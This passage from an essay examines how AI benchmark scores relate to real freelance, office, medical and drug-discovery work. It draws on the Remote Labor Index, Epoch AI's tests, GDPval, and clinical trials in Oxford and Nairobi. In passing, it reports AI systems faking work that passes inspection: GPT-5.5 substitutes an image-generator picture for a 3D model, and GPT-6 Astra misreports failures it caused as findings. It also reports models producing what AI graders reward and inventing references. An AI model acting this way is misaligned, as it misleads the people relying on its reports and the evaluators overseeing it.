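| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

Fable 5 also has an earlier published score of 16.1 percent. According to The Decoder, the evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, and the score would be 14.6 percent if it had failed the other 22. Both percentages correspond to 35 successes. The later score of 15.8 percent corresponds to 38 successes out of 240, so the model apparently passed three of the remaining 22.

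Part of the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 may be due to a change in the test set-up between the two runs. By July, the Center for AI Safety was running each model in its developer's own coding tool, with an added ability to operate graphical programs. The agents had more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics chip if needed. A second agent, the critic, opened the files and objected to flaws as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the critic accepted it or the money ran out.

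Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had $50. The organisers set the higher limit because Fable 5's tokens cost more and a $50 budget would have run out on most projects. This seems reasonable in a test of what a model can do, but a client comparing prices would find Fable 5's lead less impressive.

Some of the models' scores are also close together. With 240 projects, chance could easily move a 16 percent score by four or five points either way, so the table is weak evidence about the order of the models between Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead of all of them. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls its RLI result a large and important gain that is enough by itself to show that the model can handle previously impossible tasks.

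### A picture of a room that didn't exist

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge that opened both versions and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. The researchers adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human rate of 3.3 percent. They then tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
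|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge's scores were two to three times too high, but it ranked the models in nearly the right order. Its accuracy on the older models didn't show that it could judge well, because the researchers had set its threshold to make it accurate on them.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what such a judge can miss. The client supplied an old floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. An architect would build a 3D model of the bathroom and render the pictures from it. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model with no surface textures, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, and current agents are worst at operating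 such programs.

This result fits the cargo cult image better than any other in the RLI. The picture looked like an architect's work but lacked the model that makes such a picture useful to a builder. The result is also a reason to be careful with other benchmarks of office work, since many of them use AI judges. But a human evaluator caught the fake, so this kind of imitation doesn't raise the RLI's official scores.

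The evaluators also found that agents' success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken professionals longer, so METR's time horizon, which is based mostly on software, can't describe freelance work in general. The agents passed few projects of any length, though, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed. The type of work evidently matters a lot, as one would expect if each trade has its own skills. The models couldn't transcribe music, which is fairly quick for a skilled person, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

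### Epoch AI tests its own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, tried to hand some of his own tasks to AI systems. He knew the standards for this work better than an outside evaluator could, and he counted a task as complete only if the result was good enough that he would want to use it. The systems failed every task. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes one in which OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas had to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. It moved part of the text to one of them and made a mess of the footnotes. Ho estimated a 10 percent chance that AI could do the whole task by the end of 2026, and expected it to be very slow even then.

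The group ran a larger test in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. It had 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each received about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help.

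Epoch scored the work with a rubric, a list of the things it would expect from an employee's version. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent. If an employee had submitted any of these pieces, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

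A score of 65 percent doesn't mean that 65 percent of the job is done, because the remaining items may be the hardest. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models and set their token limits so low that 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up after seeing so many blank answers.

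Fable 5.1's trouble with graphic design is closer to what Polanyi described. The model had many examples of Epoch's style, but it put too much information in its chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one. But Epoch dropped a more basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the group now partly automates this step in its own work.

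In November, Epoch tested newer models, and again none met its standard for employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports an average of 65 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. The two models had about the same score on Epoch's general index of benchmarks, so an employer relying on it would have expected little difference between them. This is good evidence for the transfer claim, although it comes from a small set of tasks at one organisation.

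Mowshowitz makes a similar observation in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writing that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wants. He adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which is not always what the user meant. On legal assignments with detailed briefs, however, OpenAI's results show it producing work that met every requirement more than twice as often as Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Which model is better at office work may therefore depend on how detailed the brief is.

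### Tasks with everything in the prompt

The same factor helps explain why models did so much better on GDPval, a test of professional work that OpenAI published in September 2025, a month before the first RLI results. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes how professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from 44 occupations. In one task, the model plays a police firearms trainer writing a formal report for the chief about buying new rifles. Experts compared the model's work with a person's, without knowing which was which, and rated the model's as better, as good or worse.

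Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals on GDPval, while the best agent on the RLI passed only 2.5 percent of projects. Evaluators in both tests judged whether the AI's work was at least as good as a person's, so a stricter standard is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The tasks were also very different. On GDPval, models did well when the prompt contained the data, the requirements and the format. They did worse in occupations that depend on long-term relationships or on understanding what a client implies.

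An RLI project is also self-contained, because the agent gets all the client's files. A list of requirements can describe most of what matters in a report on rifles, but the brief for a ring leaves every curve of the metal to the jeweller. The RLI also requires skill with 3D, video and audio software, which GDPval's documents and spreadsheets mostly don't, so comparing the two benchmarks can't show how much of the gap is due to specification alone.

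AA-Briefcase, a test from the research firm Artificial Analysis, is more informative because models must complete ordinary office projects using information scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the leading model, Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3 percent of tasks. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources.

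Meeting every criterion is a harsh standard that a busy employee might often miss too. The pattern of mistakes is more useful than the 3 percent figure. Someone preparing a GDPval task has already found the relevant files and decided what the client needs, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

### Why better scores bring smaller savings

AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues give three reasons. Benchmark designers tend to choose questions that separate new models from older ones, so a high score shows progress but not how the model compares with a human worker. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

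Their own results suggest another reason, which is that work has to reach a certain standard before anyone can use it without corrections. The chances of meeting each requirement multiply, as they do for the moves in a long puzzle. If a report has ten requirements and a model satisfies each 65 percent of the time, the whole report is acceptable only about 1 percent of the time. At 82 percent per requirement, that rises to 14 percent, and at 95 percent, to 60 percent. Real mistakes aren't independent, so these numbers only illustrate how a model's average score can rise for a long time before the model saves anyone much work.

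Clients also have to find out which results are good. Suppose a client tries the AI first and hires a professional only if it fails. This saves money on average if

p·V > a + c

where p is the chance that the AI's work is acceptable, V is the professional's price, a is the cost of running the AI and c is the cost of checking its work. The average RLI project cost $600. Fable 5, with p = 0.158, would therefore have saved about $95 in professional fees per project, which is less than the $150 that a run could cost, even if checking were free. For Fable 5.2, with p = 0.413, the expected saving in fees is about $248. If a run again cost $150, the client would come out ahead as long as checking cost less than about $98.

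This calculation assumes that the AI is as likely to succeed on expensive projects as on cheap ones, and that failed work is worthless. A professional might take less time to repair failed work than to start again. But poor work can also make the people who receive it less productive. Jones cites a survey by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab in which 40 percent of 1,150 US workers said they had received low-quality AI-generated work in the previous month. The surveyors estimated the lost productivity at $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people, or $900 per worker.

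Hong and colleagues expect the economic impact to grow as AI reaches the required standard on more tasks, as it did with Epoch's basic charts. This seems likely for tasks that a manager can separate from the rest of a job. Whole jobs will take longer to change because, as One Useful Thing points out, most of them include tasks besides using a computer.

### Missing context and poor judgement

Most of the models that failed had the relevant facts. GPT-6 Astra set the token limit itself and could see the blank answers, Fable 5.1 had examples of Epoch's charts, and the details that models missed in AA-Briefcase were in their files. These are mainly failures of judgement or attention. A critic could still read them as support for the missing-inputs claim, on the grounds that the models lacked the knowledge professionals have, but giving the models more documents would probably not have prevented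 them.

The Center for AI Safety says that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, and that adding the critic agent improved the results. The critic was also an AI, without a jeweller's or an architect's experience. If its complaints led to better work, some of the earlier faults came from a failure to check rather than a lack of knowledge. But a critic can demand only what it recognises as better, and Hong's November report found that models preferred their own work to superior work by people.

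The RLI results suggest that models can acquire at least some taste of this kind, even though it may be tacit. The rate rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent on the same kind of brief, judged against the same professionals' work, and nobody had to write down what makes a good animation or floor plan. Software access and larger budgets explain part of the rise, but probably not the jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. Polanyi's argument therefore seems more an explanation of uneven progress than a reason to expect progress to stop.

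Missing context better explains GDPval's weaker results in jobs that depend on long relationships, and why METR's maintainers rejected some code for ignoring unwritten conventions. A colleague could supply much of this context by answering questions. Models can also gather some local knowledge themselves. When Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Like the business of Hayek's shipper, the newsletter is meant to profit from local knowledge, but the plan is not evidence that anyone will subscribe.

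The model could do this because officials had written the agendas and put them online. But someone would have had to tell it that a town's engineer distrusts a certain supplier. The RLI and Epoch's tests provide little evidence of how much such knowledge matters, because the RLI's projects are self-contained and Epoch gave models one attempt with no chance to ask a colleague. A new employee usually has months to ask questions and learn from corrections, so Epoch's scores are closer to a measure of how a model performs on its first day.

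## Medical exam scores and the treatment of patients

Levine took her main practical warning from medicine, and the pneumonia detector was one of her examples. Medicine is also a good place to test the transfer claim, because models have taken the same exams as doctors and researchers can check whether patients recovered.

### A detector that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and held out about 3,800 X-rays from Indiana as an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The network's AUC was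 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training hospitals, but 0.815 on those from Indiana.

It also did worse on each training hospital taken separately, scoring 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. This happened because 34 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays counted as pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would score 0.861. A separate network trained to tell hospitals apart was right more than 99.9 percent of the time for these two. That network picked up on the metal token Levine mentions, but nobody showed that the pneumonia detector used it.

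The researchers then varied each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases while keeping the overall rate at 5 percent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on their X-rays and 0.732 on Indiana's. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals' X-rays and 0.641 on Indiana's. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

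This is *shortcut learning*, in which a system learns to rely on a feature that, in its training data, tends to accompany what it is supposed to detect. Testing the system on new X-rays from the same hospitals won't reveal the shortcut, because it works on them too. Sometimes testing on X-rays from another hospital won't reveal it either. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is visible on an X-ray. A network that had learned to detect tubes could score well in tests at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

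Image networks can still prove helpful when tested in the setting where they will be used. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants in which radiologists read mammograms with or without AI support. With AI, they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and had 44 percent less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76 without it), although the trial didn't measure deaths. The same review describes a sepsis detection model that was already in use in hospitals but had an AUC of only 0.63 when researchers tested it independently.

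### Three kinds of question about a drug

For her claim that neural networks find correlations but not causes, Levine cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three levels of causal question. Here is an invented example, in which doctors give a drug mostly to their sickest patients:

| | Died with the drug | Died without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 24 of 80 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
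| Mildly ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 25 of 100 (25%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

*Association* concerns which things tend to occur together. Of the patients who got the drug, 25 percent died, compared with 18 percent of those who didn't. A network whose only input was whether a patient got the drug would learn to predict a higher risk of death for those who did, and its predictions would be accurate as long as doctors kept prescribing in the same way.

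*Intervention* concerns what would happen if someone changed something, such as giving the drug to everybody. Pearl writes this as P(death | do(drug)), to distinguish it from the death rate among people who happened to get it. Half of these patients are severely ill, so if severity is the only thing that influences both the prescription and the outcome,

P(death | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175

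P(death | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30

The drug saves lives, although the patients who got it died more often. We can't determine from the table whether severity is the only factor that affected both who got the drug and who died. For that, we need to know how the doctors prescribe, or run a trial that assigns the drug at random.

*Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether the drug would have saved a severely ill woman who died without it. Even a perfect trial might not settle this. If 50 percent of severely ill patients die without the drug and 30 percent die with it, the drug could be saving 20 of every 100 and harming none, or saving 50 and killing 30 others. The chance that it would have saved her is 40 percent in the first scenario and 100 percent in the second.

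Pearl is right that data from one level can't answer questions at a higher level without further assumptions, but this applies to any reasoner. An epidemiologist who had only the bottom row of the table couldn't answer the higher-level questions either.

Detecting pneumonia is only a question of association, so the network failed without being asked about causes. But causes explain why some correlations hold at other hospitals and others don't. Pneumonia produces shadows in the lungs of patients at any hospital, while the link between Mount Sinai and pneumonia depended on which patients that hospital X-rayed.

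### Trial results in the training text

Levine assumes that a network learns only from passive observation, which was true of the pneumonia detector. A language model's training text, however, includes reports of randomised trials, in which researchers intervened. The model learns which words follow which, but the text it learns from includes results of interventions, such as "patients who got the drug by random assignment died less often". Most doctors also learn what drugs do by reading about trials they had no part in.

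Agents can also run their own tests. A coding agent can test whether a line causes a bug by changing it and running the program again, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of the ARC games by trying actions. So neural networks aren't inherently confined to correlations. The reply has a limit in medicine, though, because reading can't supply the result of a trial that nobody has run, and a model can't decide by itself to run one by withholding a drug from half a hospital's patients.

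A model may also fail to apply what it has read. Levine describes asking ChatGPT in January 2023 about blood thinners for people with giant haemangiomas, which are benign tumours made of blood vessels. ChatGPT gave advice that could have been deadly and invented references to support it.

### A diagnosis that got lost in conversation

Language models soon did very well on *vignettes*, short written descriptions of a patient. In *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, GPT-4 correctly diagnosed 44 of 45 vignettes and doctors correctly diagnosed 41, a difference that could be due to chance. Models had also passed medical licensing exams.

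Researchers led by Andrew Bean and Adam Mahdi at Oxford then tested whether this knowledge reached members of the public. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, with details of symptoms, medical history and way of life. The researchers gave them to 1,298 people in Britain, who had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R. A control group used whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) gives the results:

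| | Models alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The people using a model did no better than the control group on either measure.

Some information never reached the models. The team studied about 30 conversations closely, and CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that user error seemed to account for about half the mistakes. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out where they were and how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones.

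The models' replies caused further problems. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), they often mixed good and bad suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart. A model that lists the right condition among several has in some sense identified it, but the user still has to pick it out.

The models were also sensitive to wording. Two participants described the same symptoms of a bleed on the brain, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who wrote "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while the one who wrote "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room. Medical textbooks use almost exactly the first phrase for this kind of bleed, so the model may have been responding to a familiar formula, as other models did when they subtracted Oliver's small kiwis. Two conversations are too few to rule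 out chance.

Most of the shortfall in choosing the right course of action, the decision that matters most to a patient, was there before any member of the public got involved, unlike the shortfall in diagnosis. Even with the complete scenario, the models chose correctly only 56 percent of the time, and adding a user lowered that by about 12 points.

The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. The models are also out of date. OpenAI told reporters that current versions of ChatGPT are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the version in the trial. This addresses Bean's main complaint that a model should ask the right questions, as a doctor does, instead of leaving patients to guess which symptoms are important.

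Interviewing patients is a separate skill, and some models were still worse at it than clinicians by mid-2026. In *MentalHospital* (2026), models and clinicians interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. On objective measures of clinical competence, medical trainees scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than the strongest specialised medical model, and experts scored 37 points higher. Evaluators rated the experts above the best language models for interviewing, but below them for diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment.

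### Doctors who had the answer on their screens

Doctors know which symptoms are important, so one would expect them to get more out of a model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual sources. For each case, a doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and suggested next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

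The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 percent on the same cases. The cases came from real patients but had never been public, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have written poor prompts. The researchers had refined their own prompts over several rounds, while more than half of the doctors had never used a language model or used one less than once a month. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because it gave points for each relevant piece of evidence, and a model can list it all faster than a doctor with ten minutes per case. Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-4 should diagnose patients by itself, because clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised the findings,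 which is a large part of making a diagnosis.

Levine wanted doctors to keep reasoning independently and to treat AI output as only a helpful hint. In this trial, that policy would have led to worse answers, because the model's answer was usually better than the doctor's. But doctors can't simply defer to the model either. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's mistakes misled doctors even though they had been trained to use AI.

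A model does help doctors with some tasks. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a similar trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage a patient's care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The extra time may explain part of the gain.

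### Alerts in Nairobi's clinics

All these trials used written cases. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a model with real patients. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. Whenever the officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model automatically reviews the record and shows green for no concerns, yellow for optional advice or red for a serious problem that the officer must acknowledge.

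WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how this worked for a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The model flagged a number in the record, but someone had to examine the boy in person to find out what it meant.

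*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to officers who had the tool with visits to officers who didn't, 39,849 in all. Doctors who didn't know about the tool reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group weren't feeling better, a difference that may well be due to chance.

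OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote it. Another weakness is that the reviewers saw only the notes. The tool prompts officers to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the record rather than the care. Patients' opinions are an imperfect measure too. Those given inappropriate medicines were *less* likely to seek care elsewhere, presumably because they had wanted the medicines.

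The results also depended on how Penda managed the tool's use. In the first month, officers often ignored red alerts, and treatment errors fell by only about 4 percent. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert dropped to 20 percent, but stayed at about 40 percent in the group that couldn't see the alerts.

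*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients at the same clinics. The trial recorded *treatment failure* within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. WEMU reports this as a 23 percent decrease in failures, which overstates the benefit because the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

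An expert panel of doctors again judged the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans to be better. The trial was too small to tell whether this helped patients, unless the effect was very large. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference d in an outcome with average rate p requires about 16p(1 − p)/d² patients in each group. Detecting a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent requires about 2,400 per group, but detecting a fall from 2 to 1.8 percent requires about 75,000. The trial needed more patients than this rule gives, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. One of the researchers told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

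The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. It began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the control group had probably used the tool before and learned from it. In the earlier study, officers with AI Consult had begun to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared.

The advice was mostly good. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 percent of them safe and appropriate and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of these cases and partly in 57 percent. The panel thought the officers' response was justified in 28 percent of the cases. The model cost four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics, so a clinic might reasonably use it even if the health benefit is small.

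### Model, user or test

The studies differ in how much of a doctor's work someone had done before the model saw the case:

| Setting | Who gathered the facts | What the model saw | Who acted on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, models alone | Doctors who wrote the scenario | Everything relevant | Nobody |
| Oxford, with the public | Participants, from the scenario | Whatever they typed | The participant |
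| GPT-4 alone | Clinicians who had examined the patient | The full summary | Nobody |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | Clinicians who had examined the patient | Whatever the doctor typed | The doctor |
| Nairobi clinics | A clinical officer with the patient | The record, section by section | The officer |

The models did best when someone else had gathered the facts and nobody had to act on the answer. A vignette score is therefore a fair measure of diagnosis from a complete description, but a poor guide to what happens when a worried person types two sentences into a chatbot. The main fault lies with the test, or at least with people who treat its score as a measure of both.

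That doesn't excuse the models, which chose the wrong course of action in nearly half the Oxford scenarios despite having all the facts. Patients predictably leave out symptoms, so a product for the public has to cope with that, as every doctor does. I would only blame the user where a trained person ignored sound advice, and even there Penda reduced the problem by changing the software and coaching its staff.

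A fairer test would have the model interview patients who reveal a symptom only when asked. If current models scored close to 95 percent, the Oxford result would mostly reflect how people used older chatbots. If they still scored near a third, the models themselves would be the cause.

Better questions would still not cover some cases. In three of the 12 safety incidents that Korom and colleagues examined at Penda's clinics, the tool couldn't have helped because nobody had entered the necessary details or the patient had left before the visit was over.

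## Drug discovery and the need for data and experiments

Penda's tool lacked details that a clinician could have collected, but in drug discovery, often nobody knows the missing facts. Kelly had such problems in mind when he attacked "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress.

### Kelly's case against thinkism

Kelly's argument about cancer and ageing has three premises:

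1. The answers aren't in the existing literature. Nobody, however intelligent, could work out how the body functions by reading every published paper and thinking about them.
2. New answers come from experiments, and experiments on living things take calendar time because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.
3. Simulations can't replace these experiments. A model runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and people have to check it against the real thing at the real thing's pace.

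Published papers can point to a treatment that nobody has thought of. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of papers described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's disease, which makes fingers turn white and numb in the cold. A separate set described fish oil as having the opposite effects. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment without doing an experiment, and a small trial in 1989 found that it helped some patients. A machine that reads all the literature should find more connections like this, but researchers would still have to test them, as they did with Swanson's hypothesis.

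Simulations do leave things out, but this is often harmless. The simulated solar systems, for example, lost almost no accuracy by ignoring the planets' pull on one another. But nobody knows what a simulation of a patient can safely leave out. The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt said that scientists have good computer models of atoms, electrons and proteins, but not of people (City News Service, *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*, 2026).

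Some companies are trying to build such models. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up that simulates patients who meet a trial's entry criteria and models their response to the drug. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several large trials before anyone knew the results. Five of the first six were right, including the failure of a muscular dystrophy drug that Novartis had expected to bring in $5 billion a year. The sixth wrongly predicted success for Novartis's heart drug pelacarsen. Coin tosses would get at least five out of six right about 11 percent of the time, so the record is promising but too short to rely on.

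### Amodei's answer

The best-known reply is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who used to work in biology. Amodei accepts most of these limits. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Even this AI would have to wait for cells to grow, and it would lack data that nobody had collected. Like Kelly, he gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.

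Amodei thinks the useful question is how much extra intelligence helps when everything else stays the same, which he calls the *marginal return to intelligence*. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from another pilot. He thinks the return is high in biology. By his estimate, roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as gene editing or a better microscope, accounts for more than half of all progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Many of the discoveries also came from small, cheap projects.

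He also argues that people could have made many of these discoveries years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

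CRISPR's history supports his argument less than it seems to. Francisco Mojica discovered the clue to what the system did in the early 2000s, when he found that parts of the bacterial DNA matched viral DNA. He couldn't have found these matches in the 1980s because few of the viral sequences were available, so part of the delay was a wait for data. But Mojica found them by searching databases of sequences that other people had collected, which is work that suits AI very well.

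Amodei's forecast still falls far short of the instant breakthroughs that Kelly rejects. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because some experiments depend on the results of others and each takes a minimum amount of time. Some readers think he is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that he assumes AI will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest people for 5 to 10 years, without arguing that progress will stop there. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks factors that intelligence can't replace will limit the effect.

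### The bottleneck formula

A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law makes the disagreement more exact. Suppose thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In a hypothetical 12-year drug programme, scientists spend 2 years thinking (reading, designing molecules and analysing results) and 10 years growing cells, dosing animals and following patients, so p, the share of time spent thinking, is 1/6. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the programme takes 10.2 years. If thinking takes no time, the programme still takes 10 years, which is only 1.2 times faster.

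A tenfold speed-up would require everything except thinking to fit into a tenth of the original time, or about 14 months. Greater intelligence could achieve that only by changing the experiments.

Amodei expects AI to change clinical trials. He thinks they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. The rule of thumb for trial size in the discussion of the Nairobi clinics supports this, since a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. He points out that regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months. But COVID was spreading so fast that enough people in the trials soon caught it to show whether the vaccines worked. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease might work just as well and still take many years to test.

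Ageing is the hardest case. Amodei thinks AI might make it possible to double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years, but admits that nobody may know by then whether this has worked. Researchers could learn sooner from a measurement, such as a blood test, that reliably predicted how long people would live, but they would need to follow people for years to confirm its predictions.

Drug company executives tend to expect smaller gains. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* reports that Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, thinks AI could cut the average development time from 12 years to about 8 within a decade. That 1.5-fold speed-up is larger than instant thinking would achieve in the imaginary programme, so he must expect AI to shorten other parts of the work too.

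### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the time that one programme takes, but most programmes fail. If 10 percent of programmes end in an approved drug, a company needs ten programmes for each approval. If better choices raise the success rate to 20 percent, it needs five. The same budget then produces twice as many drugs, even if each drug still takes 12 years.

Narasimhan also hopes that AI will raise the approval rate for drugs entering human trials from 8 to 12 percent. That would cut the number of programmes per approval from 12.5 to about 8.3. If failed programmes also ended a third sooner, a company running the same number of programmes at any one time would get 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as many approvals a year. This would be an enormous improvement for the industry, but far short of Amodei's factor of ten.

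Whether AI can raise the success rate depends on why drugs fail. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and the protein it acts on to a lock. Most drugs that fail in trials fit their locks, but turning those locks doesn't cure the disease. AI is getting better at designing drugs that fit a chosen protein. It has been much less successful at predicting what will happen to a cell or a patient when a protein changes, which researchers need to know to choose the right protein.

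### The measurements behind AlphaFold

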